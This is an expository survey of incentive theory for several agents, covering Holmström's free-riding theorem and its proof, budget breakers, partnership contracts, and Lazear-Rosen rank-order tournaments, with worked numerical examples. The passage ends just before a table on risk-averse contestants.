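# Incentives for Several Agents: Team Rewards, Rank-Order Tournaments and Individual Pay

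## Paying several agents whose effort cannot be seen

In economics, the theory of multi-agent incentives studies how one party should pay several others when she cannot see how hard each of them works. Economists call the party who sets the rewards the principal and the parties who respond to them agents. Examples include a sales director and her salespeople, or a regulator and the water companies whose prices she caps. The principal sees results, which depend partly on work and partly on luck, and must decide which results should count towards whose pay. She can reward each agent for its own result, reward all of them for the group's result, or make them compete and reward whoever does best. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys some fifty years of work on this choice. No scheme is best in every case; the best one depends on how the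 agents' jobs fit together, what their results reveal about their work, and how they treat one another.

Much of the difficulty is already there with a single agent.

### One agent

Suppose a wholesaler sends a salesperson to a distant town to win an order worth 10 to her. He wins it with probability 0.3 if he merely turns up and 0.6 if he prepares properly and keeps calling on the customer, but this work costs him the equivalent of 1 in time and trouble. This costly choice is his effort, e, which is 1 if he works and 0 if he does not. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word "effort" too literally, since the same model applies to a lawyer serving a client or a chief executive serving a board.

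Effort raises the expected value of the order by 0.3 × 10 = 3 and costs only 1. The first best is the set of efforts that maximises the total value of output minus the total cost of effort, regardless of who receives the money. Here it is e = 1, which yields a surplus of 6 − 1 = 5, against 3 without effort. If the wholesaler could watch the salesperson, she could achieve this by paying him 1 for working and nothing for idling. But she cannot watch him, and the result does not reveal whether he worked, because he loses the order four times in ten when he works and wins it three times in ten when he idles. A flat wage gives him no reason to work.

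When a principal cannot see an agent's effort, the agent may choose less of it than the principal wants. This problem is called moral hazard, a term that comes from insurance. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, describes a car owner who faces a 0.5 chance of theft if he parks carefully and a 0.75 chance if he does not. If his insurance covers the whole loss, he has no reason to park carefully.

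The problem has an easy solution if the salesperson has money of his own and is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares about his average gain and not about how widely it varies. The wholesaler can then sell him the town's business for a fee of 5, paid in advance, and let him keep the whole 10 if the order comes in. Effort now raises his expected income by 3 and costs him 1, so he works. On average he takes in 6, pays 5 and spends 1 on effort, so he is left with nothing and she collects the entire surplus. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this a franchise contract in its *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016).

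Smaller stakes can also work. In a version that Fleckinger and colleagues work out, the wholesaler would pay the salesperson 2.33 for an order and charge him 1 for a failure. His average pay is then 0.6 × 2.33 − 0.4 × 1 = 1, which equals the cost of his effort, and the 3.33 difference in pay between success and failure is just enough to make him work. Hidden effort by itself therefore costs the principal nothing. It becomes a problem when the agent cannot, or would rather not, bear the loss from failure.

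(There are other escapes. Holmström's lecture also lists the case where luck plays no part, and the case where slacking can lead to results that proper effort never could. In the latter, a single such result proves that the agent slacked, and the threat of a severe enough punishment keeps him working. The salesperson's problem offers neither escape.)

One reason an agent may not want to bear losses is risk aversion. A risk-averse agent will give up some average pay for steadier pay, so a principal who lets his income swing with luck has to compensate him for the swings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out the trade-off for an agent who receives a fixed sum plus a share k of output. Write r for his dislike of risk, Var(ε) for the variance of luck, β for the output that one more unit of effort adds, and c″ for the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. The best share is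 then

k = 1 / (1 + r c″ Var(ε) / β²).

If r is zero, k is 1 and the agent has the franchise contract. As luck plays a larger part or the agent becomes more averse to risk, k falls towards zero, which is a plain salary. For example, if effort costs e²/2 and r, Var(ε) and β all equal 1, the agent's share is one half. He puts in half the first-best effort, and the surplus is 0.25 instead of the first-best 0.5. Half of this shortfall comes from his lower effort and half from the risk he still bears.

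The alternative obstacle is limited liability, a rule that an agent's pay cannot fall below a floor, usually zero. It needs no assumption about tastes. The salesperson may be perfectly happy to gamble, but he has no savings, so the wholesaler can neither charge him a fee nor fine him. All she can do is promise a bonus b if the order comes in. He expects 0.6b − 1 if he works and 0.3b if he does not, so he works when

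0.6b − 1 ≥ 0.3b, that is, when b ≥ 1/(0.6 − 0.3) = 3.33.

At exactly 3.33 he is indifferent, and by convention he then works. His expected pay is 0.6 × 3.33 = 2, twice the cost of his effort. The extra 1 is his rent, the expected pay above the cost of effort. The wholesaler pays this rent because she still needs a gap of 3.33 between his pay for success and his pay for failure, and without fines the whole gap has to come from the reward for success.

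The wholesaler still gains from paying for effort here, since she keeps 6 − 2 = 4 instead of the 3 she would have if she paid nothing and let him idle. If the order were worth only 5, effort would add 1.5 at a cost of 1, so the first best would call for it, but she would have to pay 2 to get it and would do without. In general, effort is worth its cost when the order is worth more than 3.33, but she will pay for it only when the order is worth more than 6.67. Between these values, he idles even though his effort would add more than it costs.

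Rasmusen makes the same point with an executive whose effort costs him 10 and raises the chance of a profit of 400 from 0.5 to 0.9. The smallest bonus that induces him to make the effort is 25. This leaves him 12.5 on average after the cost of his effort, though he would have taken the job for 5. Rasmusen notes that others would queue for such a job.

Older work mostly assumes risk aversion, while much newer work assumes limited liability. Fleckinger and colleagues prefer limited liability because the algebra is easier, and they argue that most of the older results still hold, since both assumptions restrict how far pay can vary. One difference is that a risk-averse agent wants compensation for pure noise in a pay formula, while a risk-neutral agent doesn't mind the noise if it leaves average pay unchanged.

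### Two agents

The wholesaler now sends a second salesperson to a second town. Each wins an order with probability 0.6 if they work and 0.3 if they don't. Effort costs each salesperson 1, and pay cannot be negative. Neither one's work affects the other's chances, but their luck may be related. For example, a recession would hurt both. Economists call luck that moves all the agents' results together a common shock.

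Fleckinger and colleagues, whose model this is (the numbers are only for illustration), describe the link with a single quantity, γ. It adds to the probability that the two agents have the same result and takes away from the probability that they have different ones. If both work, the probabilities are:

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 0.36 + γ | 0.24 − γ |
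| First agent fails | 0.24 − γ | 0.16 + γ |

When γ is zero, the two agents' results are independent. A positive γ represents a common shock, and a negative γ means that one agent's good luck tends to be the other's bad luck. The top row adds up to 0.6 whatever γ is, so γ does not affect an agent's own chance of success. γ must lie between −0.09 and 0.12 to keep every probability between 0 and 1 at every combination of efforts.

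With two agents, what is best for one can depend on what the other does. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If the wholesaler offers each salesperson the bonus of 3.33 for his own order, each faces the same problem as the lone salesperson, so both working is a Nash equilibrium at any value of γ. She pays 4 in expectation, of which 2 is rent. She gains from tying one agent's pay to the other's result only if this gets the same work for less or achieves something that separate bonuses cannot. If the agents could afford to pay fines, separate contracts would already reach the first best, so tying their pay together could not improve on them.

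Fleckinger and colleagues classify pay schemes by how an agent's pay changes when the other agent does well, holding the agent's own result fixed. If the pay stays the same, the scheme is individual. The simplest example is a piece rate, a set sum for each unit produced. If the pay rises, the scheme is collective, as when the wholesaler pays bonuses only if both orders come in. If it falls, the scheme is relative, as when she pays a bonus only to a salesperson who wins an order while his colleague fails.

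Let w(H, L) be the pay of an agent who succeeds while its peer fails, and likewise for the other three combinations, with the agent's own result first. A scheme is collective if w(H, H) ≥ w(H, L) and w(L, H) ≥ w(L, L), with at least one inequality strict. It is relative if both inequalities are reversed, again with at least one strict, and individual if both are equalities. A scheme fits none of these classes if a peer's success raises the pay of an agent who succeeds but lowers the pay of one who fails.

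A tournament is a relative scheme in which the principal fixes prizes in advance and awards them by rank, whatever the margin of victory. Promotion often works this way. When several vice-presidents compete for one presidency, the winner's salary does not depend on how close the contest was.

### What several agents change

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) identifies free riding and competition as the new features when there are many agents. Free riding is easiest to see if the two salespeople work on one joint order and the wholesaler learns only whether it came in, so she has no individual results to reward. If the two share the proceeds, each bears the full burden of his own work but gets only part of what it brings in, so each has some reason to leave the work to the other. Selling them the business does not help because, as Rasmusen observes, the team that buys it has the same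 problem among its members that the employer had with them. Holmström proved that no rule for sharing out all of the output, and no more than that, solves this problem in general.

Besides motivating agents, competition can help a principal judge how much luck affected their results. If two salespeople both fail to win an order, a bad season is a more plausible excuse than if only one had failed. By comparing results, the principal can filter out some of the luck the agents share and tie pay more closely to effort. If the agents share no luck, comparing their results reveals nothing about effort.

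Agents can also influence one another in ways the principal did not intend. Under a relative scheme, both agents may be better off if both work less, since the prizes stay the same, but each is tempted to work a little harder than the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which they may escape with a side-contract to share pay or coordinate effort. Relative pay may also lead them to stop helping each other or to sabotage each other's work. Collective pay gives them a reason to help, but it can leave both idle because each expects the other to be idle. In his lecture, Holmström mentions the loss of cooperation and the risk of collusion among the reasons for caution about comparing people who work together.

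The founding works on these questions appeared within about a decade. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz defined team production as work whose product is not a sum of separate individual outputs. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that prizes awarded by rank can induce the same efficient effort as piece rates when workers are risk-neutral. Holmström published his paper on teams in 1982, three years after analysing the case of one agent in *Moral hazard and observability*. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, then asked when tournaments beat individual contracts for risk-averse agents who face a common shock. They noted that most of the literature still dealt with a principal who employs a single agent. The early papers tended to study comparison and competition, and interest in cooperation came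 later.

Ordinary pay records seldom show whether people behave as the models predict. Firms choose their contracts and workers choose their firms, so people under different schemes tend to differ in other ways too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates this with Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company that moved from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent, but about half of the rise came from more productive workers choosing to work there. A field experiment that assigns schemes at random avoids this problem, but it covers only one or a few workplaces for a limited time. In the laboratory, the experimenter can also set the cost of effort, and so can calculate the equilibrium and see how far people depart from it, though usually with small sums and artificial tasks. Records from firms, farms and sport cover larger stakes and longer careers than experiments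 do, but they are weaker evidence of what caused what. Experiments on AI agents let researchers control the rewards closely and repeat a trial many times, but they are direct evidence only about the systems tested.

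## Theory of shared output and free riding

When movers carry a piano upstairs, their employer can see whether it arrived but not how hard each mover lifted. Fleckinger and colleagues observe that in such cases only collective pay is possible and free riding becomes pervasive.

A simple example gives an idea of how bad this can get. A team has n partners, and its output is the sum of their efforts. Effort e costs a partner e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e, which rises as the partner works harder. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to output, so in the first best every partner works up to e = 1. Output is then n, the total cost of effort is n/2, and the surplus is n/2.

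If the partners share the output equally, a partner who works a little harder bears the whole cost of the extra effort but receives only 1/n of the extra output, so each partner chooses effort e = 1/n. Total output is n × 1/n = 1, however many partners there are, and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n). That is 0.75 out of a possible 1 with two partners, and 0.95 out of a possible 5 with ten.

Ten partners thus produce no more together than one person working alone. After the cost of effort, each partner is left with 0.095, while someone who worked alone and kept all his output would have 0.5, so these partners would do better to split up. Real teams often can't gain by splitting up, because their output is not a sum of separate contributions. The example assumes a sum only to keep the calculation short, and the theorem that follows does not depend on that assumption.

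### The theorem and its proof

Holmström proved in 1982 that partners cannot reach the first best by replacing equal shares with unequal ones, changing the percentages as output rises, or fining some members and giving the money to the rest.

His theorem rests on the following assumptions. Output x(e₁, …, eₙ) is certain, meaning that the same efforts always produce the same output. It rises smoothly with each agent's effort, with no increasing returns, and each agent's cost cᵢ(eᵢ) rises smoothly and at a rate that never falls. Agents are risk-neutral, so an agent's payoff is simply his pay minus his cost. Pay can depend only on total output, because nobody can observe anything else. A sharing rule gives agent i the amount sᵢ(x), which may be negative, and it satisfies budget balance:

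s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x for every x.

It matters that the condition holds for every x, because this includes levels of output that the agents never expect to see. Finally, the first best requires every agent to do some work. Under these assumptions, if there are at least two agents, no sharing rule makes the first-best efforts a Nash equilibrium.

A short argument with derivatives shows most of the reason. At the first best, the last bit of each agent's effort adds as much to output as it costs:

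∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ).

An agent who looks after himself compares that cost with what the extra output adds to his own pay:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ).

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every agent, so each agent must receive all of any extra output. But budget balance makes the slopes sᵢ′(x) add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 when there are two or more agents.

This argument assumes that pay is a differentiable function of output at the first-best level. A lump sum paid only if output reaches that level violates the assumption, and it is an obvious way to make a little slacking expensive. KC Border, in 2004 lecture notes that fill in gaps in Holmström's published proof, calls the derivative argument a "fake proof" for this reason. The argument rules out smooth pay rules but leaves open whether one that isn't smooth might work.

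The full proof closes this gap. Because only the total is visible, any shortfall could be anyone's doing. Every agent must therefore lose enough from a shortfall to be deterred from causing it, yet budget balance lets total pay fall only by the output lost. In steps:

1. Suppose some balanced rule did make the first best an equilibrium, with output x*. Pick a small shortfall δ. For each agent j there is a somewhat lower effort that brings output down to exactly x* − δ if j alone slacks. The total is the same whoever the slacker is.
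2. Let Sⱼ(δ) be the effort cost that agent j would save in this way. He stays at the first best only if he would lose at least as much in pay: sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − δ) ≥ Sⱼ(δ).
3. Add up these conditions for all n agents. By budget balance, total pay is x* in one case and x* − δ in the other, so the left-hand sides add up to δ. Hence δ ≥ S₁(δ) + … + Sₙ(δ).
4. At the first best, the last unit of output costs each agent one unit of effort cost. An agent who slacks just enough to lose a small δ of output therefore saves almost exactly δ, and the ratio Sⱼ(δ)/δ approaches 1 as δ shrinks. Dividing the inequality in step 3 by δ and letting δ go to zero gives 1 ≥ n, which is false for two or more agents.

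The argument doesn't use the slope of anyone's pay, so the result also holds for pay rules with jumps. In the ten-partner example, an agent who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095. Deterring each of the ten from doing this alone requires total pay to fall by at least 0.95 when output falls by only 0.1.

An elaborate balanced rule brings the partners no closer to the first best than fixed percentages do. Iwata, in *Team production and constant share*, shows that fixed percentages that add up to 100 can sustain any efforts that a balanced rule can. In the example, a partner with a share of 30 percent supplies an effort of 0.3, and equal percentages give the largest surplus. Ten partners can therefore reach a surplus of at most 0.95 under any balanced rule, at least if none of them randomises. To reach the first best with fixed percentages, each partner would have to receive 100 percent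 of the output, which adds up to 1,000 percent for the ten of them.

### Group penalties and the outside owner

The agents can achieve the first best if they give up budget balance. Suppose a contract pays each of ten agents 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. An agent who expects the other nine to choose e = 1 earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by doing the same. If he does less, output misses the target and he gets nothing, so his best alternative is to make no effort, for a payoff of zero. Doing more than 1 takes extra effort without raising his pay. Everyone choosing e = 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The agents receive 9 in total, and the remaining 1 is not paid out to them.

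This group penalty works because it punishes all ten agents for one agent's shortfall. If one agent works at 0.9 instead of 1, output falls by 0.1 and total pay falls by 9. Under a balanced rule, total pay would fall only by the 0.1 lost in output.

The same contract has other equilibria. An agent who expects everyone else to idle would need an effort of 10 to reach the target alone, at a cost of 50, to earn 0.9. He therefore idles too, so zero effort by all is an equilibrium. The agents also all stop working if they expect just one colleague to stay at home, because none of the others will double his own effort, at a cost of 2, to make up for him. In other equilibria the team hits the target but divides the work unfairly, for instance with five agents at 1.3 and five at 0.7. The theorem and its remedy concern only whether full effort is *an* equilibrium, and eliminating the bad ones is a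 separate problem.

The agents could promise to destroy their output if the team misses the target, or someone outside the team can take it instead. Economists call this outsider a budget breaker. She keeps the difference when payments to the agents fall short of output and supplies it when they exceed output.

A budget breaker can also use a smooth rule. Suppose she charges each of the ten agents a fee of 9.1 in advance and then pays each one the value of the entire output. Each agent now gains 1 from every unit he adds, so he chooses e = 1 whatever he expects the others to do, and the equilibrium in which everyone idles disappears. Each is left with 10 − 9.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, as under the group penalty. The budget breaker takes in 91 in fees and 10 in output, pays out 100, and keeps 1. But the fee is about ten times the 0.9 each agent earns after paying it, and few workers could pay that much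 before starting a job. Each agent would also lose 1 whenever a colleague idled.

Holmström drew from this a new explanation of why firms have outside owners. Alchian and Demsetz had explained the boss of a team as someone who monitors how the members work, sets their pay accordingly and replaces those who slack. Because the boss might also slack, she keeps whatever output remains after wages, which rewards her for monitoring well. Holmström's owner can help the team without monitoring anyone, by holding a claim on its output that allows the members' pay to fall by more than the output they lose. Holmström concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate will have an advantage over partnerships that share output among the people who produce it.

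The argument requires this separation. If the owner also works in the team and nobody can see her effort, she is one more agent. The payments to her and the workers then add up to output, and the theorem applies to all of them.

### Bribery, renegotiation and luck

Active monitoring is much more common than group penalties, even though firms using group penalties should save the cost of supervisors if the penalties work without supervision. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, attribute this to moral hazard on the part of the budget breaker. Iwata describes how the budget breaker can make a side-contract with one worker, who agrees to shirk for a small payment.

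In the ten-agent contract, she could gain a lot by bribing one agent to slack. She keeps 1 if output reaches 10, and everything if it doesn't. An agent who works ends up with a net 0.4, so a bribe of slightly more than that would persuade him to stay at home. Output would be 9, and she would keep almost 8.6. She would do better still by bribing him to slack only very slightly. He would lose his pay of 0.9 and save almost no effort, so he would want about 0.9, and she would keep about 9.1 of an output of almost 10. The other nine would have worked without pay, so agents who foresee the bribe have no reason to work.

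Andolfatto and Nosal (1997), in *Optimal Team Contracts*, reply that the objection is invalid if secret deals must satisfy the same incentive conditions as the contract itself. Such conditions would make a bribe difficult because the owner cannot observe effort. If she pays the agent in advance, he can keep the money and work anyway, which earns him another 0.4. If she promises to pay him after output has fallen short, he has to trust a promise he can hardly enforce in court. The objection thus seems strongest where the owner and a worker deal with each other for years, or where she can reward him in some way that looks innocent. She may also be able to hold up production on her own, for example by delivering materials late.

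A different worry is that the agents will not stick to the contract. Suppose output is 9.9 and the contract requires the team to destroy it. All ten would rather tear up the contract and take 0.99 each. If they expect to do so, they are back to equal sharing, and each will supply 0.1. An owner with a claim to the 9.9 solves this problem, because anything she gave up would be a pure loss to her. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that a manager who has a reason to hold the team to its contract also has an interest in seeing the team fail. The two objections are hard to answer together, since the claim that makes the owner refuse to renegotiate also makes a bribe worth paying.

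The theorem leaves out luck. Suppose output is the sum of the ten efforts plus a random amount, equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. Keep the target of 10, and let b be the sum that each agent receives if the team reaches it. If the other nine work fully, an agent who chooses e (anything up to 2) brings the team to its target with probability e/2. He therefore maximises be/2 − e²/2 and chooses e = b/2. With b = 0.9 he works at 0.45, because slacking slightly now makes him only a little more likely to lose the 0.9, whereas without luck he would lose it for certain. His colleagues reason the same way, so the team can no longer reach the target, and the only equilibrium left is for everyone to idle.

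Raising the bonus to b = 2 makes full effort an equilibrium again. But the team now misses its target half the time even though everyone works, and when it succeeds the owner must pay out 20 from an output of between 10 and 11. On average she pays out 10, which is the entire expected output. She therefore needs other funds to cover the shortfall when the team succeeds, and the agents must be willing to accept an even chance of earning 2 or nothing. The rule that charges a fee and pays each agent the whole output gives risk-neutral agents the right incentives whether or not output depends on luck, though again only if they can afford the fee.

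On balance, the theorem has held up better than the remedy of group penalties. These penalties suit a team whose output depends closely on its effort and whose owner cannot interfere with the work. Many firms meet neither condition, which may be why their managers still supervise workers directly.

### Partnerships without an outsider

Rasmusen kept budget balance and instead dropped the assumption that partners are risk neutral. When output falls short, the partners hold a lottery. In what he calls a scapegoat contract, one partner chosen at random pays a fine, and the others divide the fine and the output. In a massacre contract, every partner pays a fine except one chosen at random, who collects the fines and the output.

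Suppose ten partners can each afford a fine of 5, and output is just below 10. Under the scapegoat contract, one partner chosen at random loses 5 and the other nine get 1.67 each. Under the massacre contract, nine partners chosen at random lose 5 each and the tenth collects 55. Because the partners only move money among themselves, each receives 1 on average under either contract, the same amount he gets for certain when the team reaches 10. A risk-neutral partner would not mind the lottery, so it would not stop him from slacking, but a sufficiently risk-averse partner will not slack because he wants to avoid it.

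Rasmusen proved that a contract of this kind achieves the first best if the partners can bear large enough fines or are risk-averse enough. He also proved that if any balanced contract can achieve the first best, the massacre contract can, because no other lottery with the same average and the same maximum fine is as risky. Risk aversion helps here, whereas in incentive theory it usually keeps the principal from the first best. Iwata notes, however, that if partners cannot pay fines at all, they must be very risk-averse for the contract to work.

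The lottery has its own problem with renegotiation. Once the partners see a low output, but before they draw lots, they would all prefer to cancel the draw. After the draw, the winners will block any change. Rasmusen suggests holding the lottery after the partners have chosen their efforts but before they learn the output. Nobody expects a punishment if everyone has worked, so a partner who objects to the draw reveals that he shirked. Andolfatto and Nosal answer that this relies on rather extreme conditions about what the partners can verify during renegotiation, and that without these conditions efficient balanced contracts are again infeasible. Rasmusen also notes that if output can be low through bad luck, a massacre contract will sometimes ruin partners who all did their work.

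Legros and Matthews (1993) kept the partners risk-neutral and asked exactly which partnerships can reach the first best. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates their condition. Take any output y that a lone slacker could cause, and let eᵢ(y) be the effort at which agent i would cause it. A balanced rule with limited fines can sustain the first best if and only if, for every such y,

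y − [c₁(e₁(y)) + … + cₙ(eₙ(y))] ≤ the first-best surplus.

With two partners in the earlier example, the first-best surplus is 1. An output of 1.5 could come from either partner working at 0.5, which costs 0.125. The left-hand side is then 1.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.25, so the condition fails. An output of 1 could come from either partner idling completely, which makes the left-hand side 1 − 0 = 1, so the condition just holds. The partners therefore cannot deter small amounts of slacking. If each could only work fully or not at all, equal shares would be enough, because a partner would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from working and the same amount, half of 1, from idling while the other worked.

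Ten identical partners would fail the test even if each could only work or idle, since any one of them could have caused an output of 9. But if output would drop to 9.1 when Anna idles and to 8.8 when Ben does, the partners can tell from the total who idled, and the others can take that partner's share. When agents choose from a short list of efforts, two different slackers would rarely cause the same output. Legros and Matthews accordingly find that partnerships with finitely many possible efforts can typically reach the first best.

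Partnerships can also reach the first best when output depends on the scarcest input (a Leontief technology). If output is n times the lowest effort, a partner on an equal share who cuts his effort by 0.1 from a common level loses 0.1 in pay, which is n times what he would lose if output were a simple sum. His private incentive then matches the first best, and e = 1 for everyone is an equilibrium. The theorem does not cover this case because output has a kink where all efforts are equal, so it doesn't rise smoothly with each of them.

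Partnerships with smooth effort and smooth output can still come close to the first best if one partner occasionally slacks on purpose. In the two-partner example, partner 2 always works, while partner 1 works with probability 1 − p and idles with probability p. They split the output equally if it is 1 or 2, and partner 1 keeps any output above 2. For outputs x between 1 and 2, partner 1 gets 0.5 + (x − 1)²/2, which exactly repays his effort when partner 2 works fully, so he doesn't mind how much he works. If output is below 1, partner 1 takes all of it and partner 2 pays him a fine F. Partner 1 cannot push output below 1 by himself, because partner 2's full effort already produces 1. But if partner 2 slacks even slightly, output falls below 1 whenever partner 1 is idle, so partner 1's idleness works as a random inspection of partner 2.

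With p = 0.02, the expected surplus is 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.75 under equal shares. But because inspection is so rare, the fine needed to deter partner 2 is about 12, six times the team's largest output. If partner 2 can pay only 0.9, partner 1 must idle about a fifth of the time, and the surplus falls to 0.9. This matches Legros and Matthews's general result that only the partners' liability limits how close they can get to the first best. Nobody pays the fine in equilibrium, so actual payments stay moderate, but few partnership agreements can credibly threaten a member with the loss of several years' output.

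Legros and Matsushima (1991) derived the necessary and sufficient condition for a partnership with random output to sustain efficiency. Randomness can help if each partner's slacking makes different outcomes more likely. If Anna's slacking mostly causes disasters and Ben's mostly causes mediocre results, Anna can agree to pay Ben after a disaster, and Ben can agree to pay Anna after a mediocre result. Each then has a reason to work, and no money leaves the partnership. Legros and Matsushima also found that when liability is limited, only the partners' average liability matters for efficiency, so one rich partner can make up for several poor ones.

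All these schemes assume that partners know nothing about one another's work. This is often unrealistic, because people on an assembly line or neighbours on a cooperative farm can hardly avoid seeing what the next person does. Miller shows that if a team has at least three partners and one of them can see what just one other does, it can reach the first best with a balanced budget and limited fines. The observer reports "good" or "bad" before anyone knows the output. His pay includes a small fraction of actual output if he reports "good" and the same fraction of first-best output if he reports "bad", so he gains from reporting "bad" exactly when he has seen something that will make output fall short. If output is low, the partner he observed gets nothing after a "bad" report, and the partners he could not see get nothing after a "good" one. If the observer himself slacks, he loses the main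 part of his own share.

The scheme needs a third person to receive the forfeited money. With only two partners, the money would have to go to the observer, who could then slack and blame the other partner. Miller's observer does part of the job that Alchian and Demsetz gave to their monitor, but he is an ordinary member of the team and does not need the right to everything left after wages are paid.

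Partners do not need to send reports if they work in turn and each can see what was done before. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, constructs a balanced rule for such teams under which efficient production is the only equilibrium outcome. The rule needs neither messages nor unlimited liability, and it survives renegotiation. According to the working paper *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams*, the rule works even when partners see earlier efforts imperfectly.

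A simple rule for the two-partner example, cruder than his, shows why the order of work matters. If output reaches 2, each partner gets 1, and partner 1 keeps any excess. If output is at least 1 but below 2, partner 1 gets all of it. If output is below 1, partner 2 gets 1 and partner 1 pays the shortfall. Partner 1 works first. If he has done his full share, partner 2 can earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by working, and nothing by slacking. If partner 1 has done any less, partner 2 does best not to work, because output then stays below 1 and partner 2 gets 1. Partner 1 foresees this and does his full share. If both had to work at the same time, the rule would fail, because partner 1 could count on partner 2's effort, slack a little and get the whole output, which would be just under 2.

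## Theory of pay by rank

A principal who cannot measure each agent's output exactly may still be able to tell whose was better. Lazear and Rosen use a simple model of two risk-neutral workers to show that prizes for rank can then work as well as piece rates.

### Two contestants

The model has two identical agents, j and k. Agent j's output is eⱼ + εⱼ, where eⱼ is effort and εⱼ is luck, which averages zero and is independent of the other agent's luck. Effort costs c(e), and each extra unit costs more than the last. A unit of output is worth V. Whoever produces more gets the prize W₁, and the other gets W₂. The agents choose their efforts at the same time, and they neither collude nor sabotage each other. Lazear and Rosen had whole careers in mind. Their workers invest in skills when young, and luck lasts a lifetime, so good years don't offset bad ones.

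The equilibrium follows in five steps:

1. Agent j wins if eⱼ − eₖ is larger than εₖ − εⱼ, the difference in luck. Write G for the cumulative distribution of this difference and g for its density. The chance that j wins is then G(eⱼ − eₖ).
2. Agent j's expected payoff is W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) G(eⱼ − eₖ) − c(eⱼ). He raises his effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost: (W₁ − W₂) g(eⱼ − eₖ) = c′(eⱼ).
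3. Identical agents choose the same effort, so in equilibrium (W₁ − W₂) g(0) = c′(e).
4. Firms compete for workers until they make no profit, so the prizes add up to the expected value of output: W₁ + W₂ = 2Ve.
5. Each worker therefore gets Ve − c(e) on average. A firm that wants to attract workers picks the prize spread that makes this as large as possible, which means c′(e) = V.

The last condition is the first best. A piece rate also achieves it, since competition drives the rate up to V and a worker paid V per unit works until c′(e) = V. Nalebuff and Stiglitz likewise found that a well-designed contest achieves the first best when agents are risk-neutral.

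Step 3 shows that effort depends on the gap between the prizes, not their level. It also depends on g(0), which measures how likely the contest is to be close when both work equally hard. An extra hour of work changes the winner only if the result would otherwise have been nearly a tie.

For example, suppose V is 1, effort costs e²/2, and luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 1. The difference in luck then has a standard deviation of √2, and g(0) = 1/(2σ√π) = 0.282. The first best is e = 1, which requires a prize spread of 1/0.282 = 3.54. The prizes must add up to 2, so the winner gets 2.77 and the loser gets −0.77. If an agent raises his effort by 0.1, his chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.528. This is worth 0.028 × 3.54 = 0.1 to him, about what the extra effort costs.

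The loser has to pay. Lazear and Rosen describe the scheme as a wage equal to expected output plus a fair gamble. In this example, each agent receives a wage of 1 and stakes 1.77, and the winner takes both stakes. Since the two work equally hard, only luck decides who wins. After the cost of effort, each agent gets 0.5 on average, as under the piece rate, but the winner ends up with 2.27 and the loser with −1.27.

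If pay cannot fall below zero, the principal has to raise both prizes by 0.77 to keep the spread between them. She then pays 3.54 for output worth 2. Smaller prizes don't help, because effort shrinks in proportion, so each unit of effort still costs her 1.77 in prizes and brings in 1. With this much luck, she cannot run a profitable tournament unless the loser pays. Less luck would lower the cost per unit of effort, which is 1.77σ, but too little luck causes a different problem.

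### Why a tournament needs luck

Suppose σ is only 0.2. The same formulas give g(0) = 1.41, a prize spread of 0.71, and prizes of 1.35 and 0.65. An agent who works at e = 1 still nets 0.5 on average. If he makes no effort while the other agent works at e = 1, he almost certainly loses, but he nets the full losing prize of 0.65. Since this is more than 0.5, both agents working at e = 1 is not an equilibrium.

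It isn't stable for both agents to give up either, because a modest effort against an idle opponent is very likely to win the larger prize. No pair of efforts is therefore stable at these prizes, and each agent would have to choose its effort unpredictably.

The five steps miss this because they cover only small changes in effort. With σ = 0.2, a worker gains nothing by reducing effort slightly below 1, but does gain by stopping altogether. In this example the first-best equilibrium holds only if σ is about 0.29 or more. Lazear and Rosen acknowledge in a footnote that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

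Ewerhart (2016), in *An envelope approach to tournament design*, checked every possible deviation and found that piece rates can beat tournaments even when workers are risk-neutral. With σ = 0.2, the principal can stop the agents from giving up by cutting the prize spread to about 0.49. Each agent then exerts effort of about 0.7 and produces a surplus of 0.45, compared with 0.5 under a piece rate. Alternatively, she could make the ranking less accurate, for instance by judging each agent on a small random sample of his work.

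### Risk-averse contestants

If workers are risk-averse, the two schemes are no longer equivalent. Let r again be the worker's dislike of risk, and keep V = 1 and effort cost e²/2. Lazear and Rosen's approximations for the best version of each scheme give these efforts:

- under a piece rate, e = 1/(1 + rσ²);
- under a tournament, e = 1/(1 + πrσ²).

The piece-rate formula is the same as the formula for the best share k with a single agent. In the tournament, luck counts π times as heavily, because a prize spread large enough to induce full effort moves income 1.77σ above or below its mean, giving a variance of πσ². The employer therefore has to weaken incentives more than under the piece rate. If rσ² exceeds 0.56, she weakens them so much that income varies less in the tournament than under the piece rate, but the worker also earns less on average.

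Lazear and Rosen could not settle whether piece rates or tournaments are better in general. They found that the piece rate is always better if luck is normally distributed, effort costs are quadratic and workers have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a worker's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on his wealth. They reported that the tournament is sometimes better if richer people mind a given gamble less. Their example is a worker whose utility is half the square root of his income and who starts with wealth of either 100 or 25. The table gives his average utility for some of their cases. The last column is a direct recalculation of his average utility at a piece rate of exactly 1, and the best piece rate must give him at least that much.

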